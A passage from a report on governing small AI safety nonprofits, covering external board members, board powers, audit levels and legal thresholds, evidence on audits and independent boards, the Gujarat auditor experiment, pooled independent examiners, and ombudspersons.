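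Effective Ventures began vetting board candidates thoroughly after FTX collapsed. It interviewed them, used a series of prompts to have them declare conflicts, and asked them to name controversies that might surface. It also searched their social media, consulted the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team and gave its project leaders a chance to object. It spoke to one referee the candidate named and to others it found itself. Group A, with six staff, could manage with the conflict declaration, two interviews and one referee it finds itself. That referee is likely to be more informative than one the candidate names, because candidates rarely name people who would criticise them.

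Candidates should vet the group as well. In The Irish Times' *Are directors of founder-led companies being set up to fail* (2024), Pippa Begg, co-chief executive of the advisory firm Board Intelligence, said that prospective directors should find out who holds the votes and which decisions reach the board. She is wary of founder-led companies that lose many outside directors, because resigning may have been their only means of control. The same questions apply to charities, and a group should expect serious candidates to ask for the phone numbers of former board members.

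A new member then needs the governing document, two years of accounts and minutes, the conflicts register and proof of directors' insurance, which Wise and Gooen recommend for every board. Separate conversations with the bookkeeper and a few junior staff are at least as useful. New members can also compare notes with board members at other organizations in a Slack community that Robcraft introduced in April 2025, according to *Nonprofit governance*, the EA Forum's index of posts.

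Wise and Gooen cite an estimate of at least two hours a month per board member once a group has about five full-time staff, and far more in a crisis. Two hours is enough to read the papers and attend a meeting, but not to investigate anything. Staff also have to coordinate the board, which two organisations with about 40 staff estimated took them 6 and 20 hours a month.

### Five powers to put in writing

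Well-meaning board members still need to know what they are allowed to do. *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board*, a law review article, quotes the head of a network of Jewish funders, who said that nobody on the boards behind a series of scandals had "bad will", but that the boards lacked the mechanisms for more effective governance.

*Unweirding Boards* (Robcraft, 2025) found similar confusion in interviews with about 30 founders, board members and staff of effective altruist organisations. Some boards only gave advice, some largely approved whatever management proposed, and others were partly involved in daily operations. Only a handful of organisations had spelled out who decides what. Several board members said they lacked the information to do their job, while one executive complained of spending a lot of time on the board's questions and getting little back. Robcraft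 says his sample isn't representative, and people who agree to discuss boards with a governance adviser probably think about them more than most, so the typical organisation may be even less clear about its board's role.

Five powers are worth writing into the bylaws.

The board's first power is to hire, appraise and dismiss the chief executive. Robcraft observes that only a governing body "with teeth" can remove a founder who is doing badly. The law normally gives the board this power, but on a board of five, a founder with a vote and two loyal friends can block a dismissal. The bylaws can exclude the chief executive from any vote on their own job or pay. If three of the five members are external, they then outnumber the one remaining insider. The board should also appraise the chief executive every year against written goals and always have an agreed interim replacement.

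A commenter on *Nonprofit boards are weird* argued that many groups begin as one person's mission, and that removing that person leaves a "zombie org" that soon dies. In such a group, the board's power to close it in an orderly way and pass on the remaining money may be more useful than its power to remove the founder. Still, some organisations have changed leaders after things went seriously wrong, and Wise (2023) collected advice from about eight people at such organisations in *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails*.

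External members also need a read-only login to the bank account and the ledger, and the right to talk to any employee without asking the director first. Wise and Gooen suggest that board members interview junior staff, hold office hours or attend staff events, since junior staff see a different side of the organisation. The bylaws should add that board members may ask staff questions but not give them instructions, so that junior staff don't end up with several managers.

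The third power is to meet without management. Fifteen minutes is enough, provided it happens at the end of every meeting. If the board only asks the director to leave when something is wrong, the request will sound like an accusation, and members will put off making it.

A budget for outside advice lets the external members hire a lawyer or an accountant without the director's signature. They should choose the lawyer before they need one. Robinson regrets that Effective Ventures picked its outside lawyers under time pressure. The lawyers varied a great deal in quality, and some of their advice proved too broad when his team questioned it. A small budget will buy little more than a first opinion. Effective Ventures' independent investigation into its relationship with FTX, together with related legal work, cost over $750,000, three-quarters of what group A spends in a year.

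External members need protection from removal by the founder. Each should have a fixed term. The board should be able to end it early only for reasons listed in the bylaws, such as missed meetings or an undeclared conflict of interest, and only by a vote that excludes the founder. Changing that clause should require the consent of most of the external members. The law can override such a clause. In an English charity set up as a company, for example, the legal members can remove a trustee by a simple majority, even if the articles forbid it. If the founder and two friends are the only legal members, they can still remove any external trustee, so the group should make every trustee a legal member before relying on the clause.

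### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had nearly every formal power a board can have. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and no investor could vote them out. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four had no job at OpenAI, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist.

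The directors gave the staff and the public few details about Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and had almost no warning, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Besides their loyalty to Altman, they had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

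OpenAI's directors could lawfully dismiss Altman, but they could not make staff stay and work for his successor, and Microsoft offered to hire those who left. In a small charity, the main funder can have similar influence. Wise and Gooen point out that a dominant funder can force a change of leadership by threatening to withdraw its money, even without a seat on the board. It could also undo a change of leadership by offering to fund the departing leader's next organisation.

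A board can prepare for this. Members who already know the staff will have some idea who would leave, and a written record of the director's appraisals gives them reasons they can show people. The group can also ask its main funder to promise, in the grant agreement, to keep paying for six months after any lawful change of leadership, which the funder can do without taking sides. Still, staff are sometimes right to side with the director. If a board has explained its reasons fully and almost nobody accepts them, it should consider whether it has made a mistake.

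### One board for a dozen projects

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American, each with its own board. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects, including the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with combined budgets of more than $100 million. Neither charity had a chief executive, so the volunteer board members made the executive decisions themselves, which left nobody to supervise those decisions.

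Robinson says that the board members gave more time than is usual at a nonprofit, but divided it among so many projects that each got too little. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were really using the charities' unrestricted funds. The charities had no clear process for dealing with a project that ran out of money. Robinson understands that the boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed, but took few significant steps until afterwards.

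Both charities then hired chief executives, which by his count reduced the main decision-makers from seven to two. The boards changed completely. According to the accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) (2024), eight people served as trustees in the year to June 2024. Five of them resigned during that year, and the other three had all joined in May 2023 or later. Robinson's reasons for the departures include burnout, a misconduct claim, disagreements with the leadership, and recusals that left some members unable to contribute much. The new members noticed things their predecessors had missed, but they had no memory of earlier crises. The work was also heavy, with the boards meeting for an hour twice a week for many months, even after the chief executives arrived.

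The new members declared conflicts at every vote and often recused themselves when the rules did not require it. Robinson welcomes this but worries that they overdid it and that the boards lost useful advice and votes. By October 2024, one board had only four members and the other three, which he considers too few for a permanent organisation. The charities had by then decided to turn all their projects into separate organisations, partly so that each could have a board's full attention. He planned a board of five for the Centre for Effective Altruism once it became independent.

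A project that stays with a fiscal sponsor cannot expect such attention from the sponsor's board, and Robcraft notes that sponsored groups often have no board of their own. Robinson suggests trying an advisory board for each project. An advisory board has no legal power, but the sponsor can agree by contract to show it the project's accounts and to consult it before hiring or dismissing the project's leader. Wise and Gooen advise settling in advance who can dismiss that leader, so the project's staff should ask the sponsor about this before they sign the agreement.

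### Are there enough candidates?

Effective Ventures struggled to fill its senior roles despite being at the centre of the effective altruism movement. Robinson lists the reasons as stress, public criticism and confidential problems that candidates could not learn about before they joined. A less well-known group may have an easier job to offer, but fewer people will hear about it.

The Good Governance Project opened a directory of would-be board members in October 2022. In *Update from the EA Good Governance Project*, Grayden (2023) reported that the first four months had cost about £300. The directory had 60 candidates, and 28 organisations had signed up to view it. Five had requested contact details, but the project knew of no appointments. By August 2024 the directory listed 159 candidates, 28 organisations had requested details, and at least three had appointed someone. Organisations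 had asked about 76% of the candidates, so a lack of interest does not explain the low number of known appointments. The project may not have heard about some appointments, and a group filling one seat may consider a dozen people. Demand for help has since grown, and Robcraft wrote in December 2025 that he had put off writing more of his series to handle requests, including those for free reviews of how a group's board works.

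If 100 AI safety groups each wanted a board of five, they would need 500 people. That is more than three times the 159 in the directory, which also serves charities working on global health and animal welfare. If half of the 159 passed the externality test, about 80 would be available. The table shows how many groups they could supply with external members.

| Board in each of 100 groups | External seats | People needed at one seat each | People needed at two seats each |
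|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, all external | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Five members, three external | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Three members, two external | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Any size, one external | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The 80 people in the directory could fill only the last arrangement, and only if some of them served on two boards. Outside the directory, any large city has thousands of accountants, lawyers and retired managers who could do the work. But Wise and Gooen heard that people with fewer ties to the movement are less willing to give their time to its boards. At two hours a month each, 300 external members would work only 7,200 hours a year, about the same as four full-time employees. The difficulty is finding 300 people who will accept legal responsibility for somebody else's organisation.

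When Grayden launched the directory, he suggested recruiting board members from a neglected group, the many people in effective altruism who work in business and donate part of their salaries. He thought people with significant business experience should hold at least a quarter of board seats. These donors don't need a grant or a job from the field, so they can often pass the questions about money, unless they work for an AI company. Roughly half of the first 60 candidates were donors of this kind.

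Sharing members is the easiest way to fill more board seats from a limited pool of candidates. But Wise and Gooen warn that people hesitate to criticise somebody with influence at several possible employers, and that one person's scandal can damage every group they serve. A shared member may also face crises at two organisations at once. Tasha McCauley was still a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity, which was dealing with the aftermath of FTX, when she and three other OpenAI directors dismissed Altman. A sensible limit for each person is probably two small groups with different funders, or one large organisation.

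Paying board members a fee might attract busier people. This is legal in the United States but uncommon, and the think tank Rethink Priorities began trying it for this reason. British charities generally can't pay their board members. Payment weakens independence if a member comes to rely on it, so the fee should be flat, small compared with the member's other income, and fixed for the whole term. American volunteers who receive more than $500 a year lose the protection of a federal law that limits their personal liability, which makes insurance more important.

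A board of three has fewer seats to fill, but one recusal and one illness leave a single member, so it is more likely to be stopped by the lack of a quorum than group B's board of five, which was. For a group as small as A, a board of three with two external members is a reasonable start if the bylaws let it grow to five. A board of the founder and two friends would lose its quorum just as easily and provide almost no check.

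### What studies of independent boards have found

Most of the evidence comes from companies. A meta-analysis of 135 studies from more than 20 countries by Neville, Byron and colleagues (2019) found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct*, a summary from Lehigh University, where two of the researchers were based, adds that corruption in the surrounding country can overpower the effect.

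The researchers found less misconduct where the whole board was more independent, where the audit committee was more independent, and where the chair and chief executive were different people. According to Lehigh University, the link was strongest for the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting, legal compliance and risk. This gives a small group some reason to recruit a financially skilled outsider first and to choose someone other than the founder as chair.

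These are only correlations. Honest managers may be more willing to appoint independent directors, which would make boards look more effective than they are. Companies may also appoint them after a scandal, which would make boards look less effective. "Independent" here means only that a director has no substantive relationship with the firm beyond the board seat, so a close friend of the founder could qualify.

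No study gives an effect size that a six-person nonprofit could apply to itself. To illustrate a worthwhile effect with invented rates, if four groups in a hundred had a serious case of misconduct each year, and external members prevented a quarter of those cases, the hundred groups together would avoid one case a year. At similar rates, no single group could tell from its own history whether its board had helped.

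Another weakness of the data on charities is that American charities must publicly disclose only the thefts and other misuses of assets they have identified. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, used these disclosures to examine eleven measures of governance in 1,528 charities. A charity whose board never looks for misuse may report nothing and appear honest, while one that appoints a careful treasurer may suddenly appear to have a problem.

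### Would outsiders dilute the mission?

Founders have a serious objection, which is that a board member who doesn't share the group's view of AI risk may steer it, one reasonable vote at a time, towards safer and more respectable work. One who doesn't understand the field may also block a good project or approve a bad one. A commenter on Robinson's post recalled wanting Effective Ventures to hire more experts from outside effective altruism. To support the case, he listed the major problems he knew of and whether such experts had helped. They had done better than insiders in some cases and worse in about as many. A second person who tried the same exercise got similarly mixed results.

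Those lists mostly concern people doing the work, and another commenter replied that experts start at a disadvantage when they arrive after insiders have created a problem. Even so, the lists are a good reason not to assume that an outsider will know better. Robinson still thinks the movement undervalues experience, especially in law and finance, but he also wants board members to understand its trade-offs. He admits that the people with the most context tend to have the most conflicts of interest.

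A board can address part of this by requiring different majorities for different decisions. If three of five board members are external, their three votes could be enough to dismiss the director, order an investigation or reject a contract with a relative. None of these decisions requires a view on when superintelligence will arrive. Changing the group's purpose could require four votes, so the external members could not do it alone. English law has a similar protection for a charitable company's purposes, which can be changed only with 75% of the company members' votes and the Charity Commission's consent.

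This doesn't stop slower drift through budgets and hiring. To guard against that, the group has to choose board members who accept the mission and have no stake in the group. Founders could also be wrong about the direction, and what they see as dilution may be the first informed disagreement the group has heard.

### When investors hold seats

In a small company, the shareholders elect the directors. A typical board after the first investment has a founder, a representative of the investment fund and one outsider. The fund's representative isn't external, because the fund profits if the company grows and may also own shares in the AI companies that the lab evaluates. But investors provide a check that many charities lack. They have money at risk and receive regular accounts, and some are willing to replace a founder.

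On a board made up of a founder, an investor and an external director, the external director has the deciding vote only when the other two disagree. Those two are most likely to agree about a valuable customer. Suppose a lab earns 40% of its revenue from testing one company's models, and that company asks it to delay an embarrassing result. The founder and the investor both have a reason to say yes, and together they can outvote the external director. The external director therefore needs a veto over a short list of decisions, such as withholding findings, taking investment from a company under evaluation, changing the lab's public purpose or selling the lab.

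The founders should write the veto into the charter before they raise money, while they still hold all the shares. The charter should also protect the outside director from removal, because shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director. Delaware law allows a charter to give a separate class of shares the right to elect one director, and then only the holders of that class can remove that director without cause. A nonprofit with no investment in the lab could hold those shares. The charter should also cover vacancies, given that Luthien's founders have indefinitely postponed filling their seat. It could bar the company from making any decision on the veto list while the seat is empty.

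## Arranging audits that neither management nor the main funder controls

External board members usually learn about a group's finances from its director. An audit gives them a second source, but that source isn't independent if the director hires the auditor. Having the main funder hire the auditor doesn't solve the problem, because the grantmaker who argued for the grant may not want to hear that the group wasted it. The alternative is a funder-independent audit, in which neither management nor the main funder can choose, pay or dismiss the auditor at its own discretion.

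### Four levels of financial checking

Accountants sell several services that outsiders tend to call "an audit". The cheapest is a compilation, in which an accountant arranges the group's own figures into standard financial statements without testing them. If the bookkeeper has invented a supplier, the false invoices go into the statements along with the real ones.

The next level is a review in the United States or, in a somewhat different form, an independent examination in the United Kingdom. A reviewer questions management and looks for odd patterns, such as travel costs that doubled while staff numbers stayed the same. An independent examiner also compares the accounts with the records behind them, then reports whether anything suggests the accounts are wrong. In *Significant changes are coming to charity audit thresholds in England and Wales*, the accountancy firm Azets describes an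 examination as less intensive than an audit and warns that it may give less assurance.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of tests in advance. The accountant might pick 25 payments and look for an invoice and an approval for each, then report that 23 had both and two had no approval. She gives no overall opinion, so the work is only as useful as the list of tests. A director who writes the list can leave out his own expenses.

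A full audit ends with an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are fair. The auditor studies who can authorise payments, tests a sample of transactions and gets evidence from outside the group, for instance by asking the bank to confirm the balance. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to a reader, and often set that threshold at around 1% of spending, which would be $10,000 for group A and $150,000 for group C. A fiscal sponsor that spends $50 million a year might have a threshold of $500,000, so its auditor could give a clean opinion without opening the files of a project that spends $300,000.

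| Level | What the reader gets | Rough US fee |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Tidy statements, no assurance | $1,500–$5,000 |
| Review | A statement that the accountant noticed nothing wrong | $4,000–$12,000 |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The result of each listed test, no opinion | $3,000–$15,000 |
| Full audit | An opinion on the accounts as a whole | $12,000–$50,000 |

These fees are planning estimates, and quotes vary with how well the books are kept. British examinations can be much cheaper. *New financial thresholds* (Kopic, 2026) reports that exempting 11,000 very small charities from examination should save them about £7.8 million a year, or roughly £700 each. A $15,000 audit would cost A 1.5% of its spending, and a $45,000 audit would cost C 0.3%.

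### When the law requires a check

The thresholds for England and Wales rose on 30 September 2026. The table lists them with the US rules most likely to apply to small AI safety groups.

| Where | Trigger | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Income over £40,000 | Independent examination |
| England and Wales | Income over £500,000 | Examination by a professionally qualified examiner |
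| England and Wales | Income over £1.5 million, or assets over £5 million with income over £500,000 | Full audit |
| California | Yearly revenue of $2 million or more, leaving out government money that already requires an accounting | Full audit, open to the public, and an audit committee |
| US federal grants | Spending $1 million or more of federal money in a year | Single Audit, which also tests compliance with the grant rules |

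According to the British government's guidance, *Changes to charity accounting and reporting*, the new English thresholds apply only to financial years that end on or after 30 September 2026. A charity whose year ended in March 2026 must use the old thresholds, including an audit above £1 million of income, even if it is still preparing those accounts in December. Scotland has lower thresholds, according to ICAS's *Timing of charity financial threshold changes in England and Wales confirmed*, though its audit threshold also rose for accounting periods that began on or after 1 January 2026.

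If group A were an English charity, its income of about £750,000 would require a qualified examiner but no audit. In California it would need neither. Group B would need an audit in both places. California's test ignores reserves, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, fell below the audit threshold in 2024, when it had little revenue and lived mainly on its reserves. Private companies in the United States, such as Luthien, generally don't have to be audited, although investors can demand it.

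California's rule on audit committees is worth copying for nonprofits of any size. The committee recommends which auditor the board should hire or dismiss and can negotiate the auditor's fee. No employee, including the chief executive, may sit on it. Its members don't have to be on the board, so a group with one external board member can add a retired accountant.

### Do audits prevent theft?

Harris and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, in a study of American charities. They started with 1,177 disclosures of stolen or misused assets by tax-exempt organisations for the years 2008 to 2012. An organisation must disclose a loss above $250,000, or above 5% of its yearly receipts or total assets, so a theft of just over $50,000 at group A would have to be disclosed. After removing unions, credit unions and filings that described no actual theft or misuse, they had 764 cases. They matched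 each case with a charity of nearly the same size, from the same year and field, that had disclosed no such loss. Just over half of the cases came from charities that spent less than $1 million a year.

Of the charities with a diversion, 52% had an audit, compared with 67% of the others. After controlling for ten other governance measures and for age, growth, complexity and spending on programmes, the researchers reported that having an audit was associated with about a 35% lower likelihood of diversion. They seem to have taken that percentage directly from a regression coefficient of −0.35. In a logistic regression, the method they describe, this coefficient means about 30% lower odds, so 30% is the safer figure to use.

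Two cheaper practices were also associated with fewer diversions: a written conflict-of-interest policy and board review of the annual tax filing before it is submitted. The share of independent board members showed no clear link to diversions once the researchers put all the measures into one model. This somewhat weakens the case for external board members. However, the tax authority's definition of independence, like the one in the company studies, ignores friendship, and independent boards may be more likely to order audits.

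Harris and colleagues claim only an association. Charities that pay for audits may also employ better bookkeepers. The governance data come from the year the charity learned of the loss, so some charities may have hired an auditor because of a theft. Audits also uncover hidden thefts, so the true effect could be larger than estimated. In 2008 and 2009, however, the link with audits was too weak to distinguish from chance. Harris and colleagues also describe a study by Holtfreter (2008) of 128 nonprofit frauds. She found that organisations with an anonymous hotline lost less money per fraud, but found no consistent effect for audits.

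If an audit really does prevent 30% of diversions, and one in a hundred groups of A's size would otherwise suffer one each year, it would take about 333 audits to prevent one case. At $15,000 each, those audits would cost $5 million. The average loss in the 319 cases with a reported figure was $1.5 million, which is more than A spends in a year. Fear of theft is therefore a poor reason for A to buy a full audit that the law does not require. The calculation would change if A had a volunteer accountant or a funder that insisted on audited accounts.

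### Harm that leaves the accounts in order

A financial auditor checks whether the accounts describe the spending correctly, and a group can do a lot of harm while keeping accurate accounts. Suppose group C spends $2 million training researchers, and most of them then take jobs making AI models more capable, which C believes is dangerous. The auditor has nothing to report, because the invoices are real and the board approved the budget.

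Mistreatment of staff may appear in the books only as a payment. If group B gives $40,000 to a departing employee who complained about the director, the auditor may check that the payment was authorised and recorded under staff costs, but she has no reason to phone the employee. Misleading research can leave even less of a trace. A researcher who tests a model forty times and publishes only the five most alarming results spends the same on computing as one who publishes all forty.

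The auditor did the work set out in the engagement letter and is not at fault for any of this. But donors may take a clean opinion as a general certificate of good conduct, and a group that advertises its audit in a fundraising appeal encourages them to.

### An integrity audit

A group can cover some of this ground by giving an examiner a wider list of agreed-upon procedures. The external board members should write the list, and the examiner should choose the samples. For group B the work might take 50 hours:

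- Grants and contracts (10 hours). The examiner picks ten at random and adds every payment to a relative, board member or former colleague of the director. She checks who proposed and approved each one and whether anyone should have recused themselves, then contacts a few recipients to confirm the amount and the work.
- Expenses (5 hours). She tests 25 random claims, along with all the claims of the director and of whoever approves the director's claims.
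- Declarations of interest (10 hours). She compares ten declarations with professional profiles, company registers, other charities' filings and the acknowledgements in papers. She also looks in the minutes to see whether people with conflicts left the room.
- Public claims (15 hours). She chooses ten statements from the website, research reports and fundraising appeals, and asks for the evidence behind each.
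- Report (10 hours). Management may correct factual errors, but the examiner decides what stays in.

An examiner could check a claim like ControlAI's count of 279 lawmakers briefed by drawing fifteen names from the list and asking for a calendar entry or an email about each meeting. For a research result, she could ask for every run of the experiment, including the unpublished ones, and have someone repeat one of them. An accountant can check grants and expenses, but checking research claims requires someone who understands the methods, so the audit may take two people.

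At $200 an hour, B would pay $10,000, or 0.25% of its spending. A 25-hour version for A would cost $5,000, and a 100-hour version for C would cost $20,000.

Random samples catch common problems more reliably than rare ones. If one expense claim in ten is improper, a sample of 25 has about a 93% chance of including at least one improper claim, but that chance falls to about 22% if only one in a hundred is improper. The list therefore also includes every payment to insiders, where a single bad item would matter most.

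The examiner will still miss what nobody wrote down, such as a friendship that two people both omit from their forms. The examiner can also miss a weak result that a researcher sincerely believes, because the researcher will produce evidence for it. The integrity audit also doesn't protect mistreated staff who speak up, so they need an ombudsperson.

### The factories of Gujarat

Someone has to pay the auditor, and whoever pays can hire a different one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from audits of polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work and pay.

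Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed to send the regulator a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. The regulator trusted these reports so little that it barely reviewed them, even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit one plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

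The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This flat fee covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges that did not compete for these clients returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
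4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant below the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

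Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more truthfully about the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Auditors' readings still bunched just under the limit more than the back-check readings did, so some false reporting remained.

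The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator, which could have a plant's electricity cut off, reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report was riskiest for these plants. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

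They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What carries over to small nonprofits

Random assignment, a flat fee and back-checks all work on a small scale. For a back-check, a second examiner can repeat a fifth of the first one's tests without telling her which. The fee has to cover the hours, because an examiner on half pay will skip some of the work no matter who hired her. Rotation alone does little. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but they still had a strong incentive to please the next one.

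The size of the effect probably does not carry over to ordinary financial audits. Gujarat's auditors were selling passing reports, and everyone in the market knew it. An accounting firm that audits group B has a licence to protect, can be sued, and may have hundreds of other clients, so it can afford to lose B. An integrity auditor from the AI safety field is in a weaker position because she may want her next contract from a nearby group and has no professional body to answer to. Assigned examiners would therefore help most with the wider integrity audit.

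Two other differences limit what a small group can expect. A second person can remeasure pollution, but two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a research summary misleads, so paying the first for accuracy would reward agreement with the second. And the factories cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, whereas a nonprofit's examiner has only the board or a funder to enforce her findings.

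### Anthropic pays Accenture

AI companies face the same problem on a far larger scale. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

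Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should instead come from a pool or from government, neither of which exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture also have other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models.

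Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so the company as a whole does not depend on it. But the people who built a business around Claude have much more at stake than the average shareholder. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

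Anthropic deserves credit for stating the flaw openly, but that doesn't remove it. Small groups can avoid the worst of it more easily than Anthropic can by never hiring the examiner's firm for other work, because an accountant who also keeps the books or advises on fundraising has more income to lose.

### Pooling money and assigning the examiner

Several writers have proposed roughly the same arrangement for AI companies that the researchers tried in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie want the companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that selects and pays the assessors. Assessors would rotate and have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government create a body to accredit auditors, assign them to companies and finance the system through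 opt-in industry fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

A pool for small nonprofits needs no legislation. Ten groups could set one up with a contract, in these steps:

1. The groups sign up for three years and agree on one list of procedures. Each pays its yearly fee before the work starts and gets no refund if it leaves.
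2. They appoint an administrator, such as an accounting firm or a charity in another field, that has no grants from their funders and sells them nothing else. The appointment also lasts three years, and no single group can end it.
3. The administrator recruits four or five examiners and collects their declarations of interest.
4. It draws an examiner for each group by lot. A group may object only by naming a conflict, and the administrator decides whether to draw again.
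5. The examiner gets a flat fee on delivering the report, whatever it says. Another examiner repeats a fifth of the tests.
6. The report goes to the external board members and the administrator on the same day. The administrator publishes a summary with the group's reply, and announces any group that withdraws.

Suppose six of the ten groups resemble A, three resemble B and one resembles C. At the prices above, their integrity audits would cost $80,000 a year. Back-checks would add about $16,000, and the administrator might charge $15,000. The independent arrangement would then cost about $111,000 a year, 39% more than the audits alone.

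If the groups divided the bill by spending, C would pay about $50,000 for an audit it could buy for $20,000. It would be tempted to leave, and if it did, the others would have to pay more. If each group pays for its own audit plus 39%, A pays about $6,900, B about $13,900 and C about $27,800. A's fee is 0.7% of its spending, which is a lot for one check, so the smallest groups might have an audit every second year. A donor could also subsidise them, provided it gives the money for the full three years and has no say over examiners or reports. Most of the fees will come from funders' grants anyway, but the pool prevents a funder or a director from cutting the examiner's pay after seeing the findings.

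The contract can cover an integrity audit completely, because no law specifies who must appoint the examiner. But for a legally required audit, the charity normally has to appoint the auditor itself. The pool can still nominate a firm, and the external board members can commit to accepting it unless they find a conflict.

The administrator is the part of this arrangement most likely to be captured. If ten directors who know one another decide whether to renew its contract, it has the same incentive to please its clients as an auditor in Gujarat, but with ten clients instead of one. The external board members of the ten groups should make that decision together, without the directors. The pool also needs examiners from outside the groups' social circle, and it may be hard to find four or five people who understand AI research but want nothing from the field. Academic statisticians and retired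 science journalists could check many of the public claims.

A group that cannot find partners can still make its audit partly independent. Its external board members can choose the examiner, sign a three-year engagement letter that the director cannot end, and receive the report first.

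## Appointing an ombudsperson a small group can afford

Staff who know about a problem an audit would miss need someone they can safely tell. In a group of six, the person who handles complaints is often the director or somebody the director hired. An ombudsperson is someone independent of the director whom staff can talk to. She listens, explains the group's policies, helps people work out what they want, and can pass on a message or sit in on a difficult conversation. She can also warn the board about a problem without revealing who raised it.

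Small groups need what the International Ombuds Association calls an organizational ombuds. The association's *How to Select or Hire an Ombuds* describes this person as a neutral who helps people resolve disputes informally and does not investigate complaints or represent either side. Many governments have a different kind of ombudsman, who investigates complaints from the public.

### The four standards

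The International Ombuds Association has four standards: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Its *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing rules beside proposed clarifications, which keep all four standards.

An independent ombudsperson reports to the highest possible authority, holds no other post that could compromise her, and decides alone whether and how to take up a concern. Group A's operations manager can't fill the role because the director sets his salary. To be impartial, the ombudsperson must have nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. She also doesn't argue the complainant's case, though some people who come to her expect her to.

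Informality means that nobody has to consult the ombudsperson, and that she makes no decisions and takes no part in disciplinary proceedings. She keeps no permanent records of confidential information. Confidentiality covers both what people tell her and the fact that they came to her. She may disclose something if the person agrees and she thinks it wise, if she sees an imminent risk of serious harm, if she has to defend herself against a formal misconduct complaint, or if the law compels her.

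The law can compel an ombudsperson to disclose confidential conversations more easily than it can compel a lawyer. According to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026), American ombudspeople cannot count on courts to recognise a right to stay silent, so one who receives a subpoena may have to choose between breaking her promise of confidentiality and risking punishment for contempt. The resolution urges states to pass a model law that would protect her conversations and notes. By mid-2026 the International Ombuds Association (2026) and the bar association had formed a taskforce to plan lobbying for the law. Until states pass it, a group should promise confidentiality only as far as existing law allows.

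### Human resources, investigators and the law

A human resources manager works for management. If an employee tells the manager about harassment, the manager may have to act on it even if the employee doesn't want that. A formal investigator hears both sides, collects evidence and reaches a finding, so the accused person usually learns what the complaint is and can often tell who made it. Legal channels, such as a regulator, an employment tribunal or a whistleblowing procedure, can bring protection and penalties, but they have deadlines and rules about what counts as a complaint.

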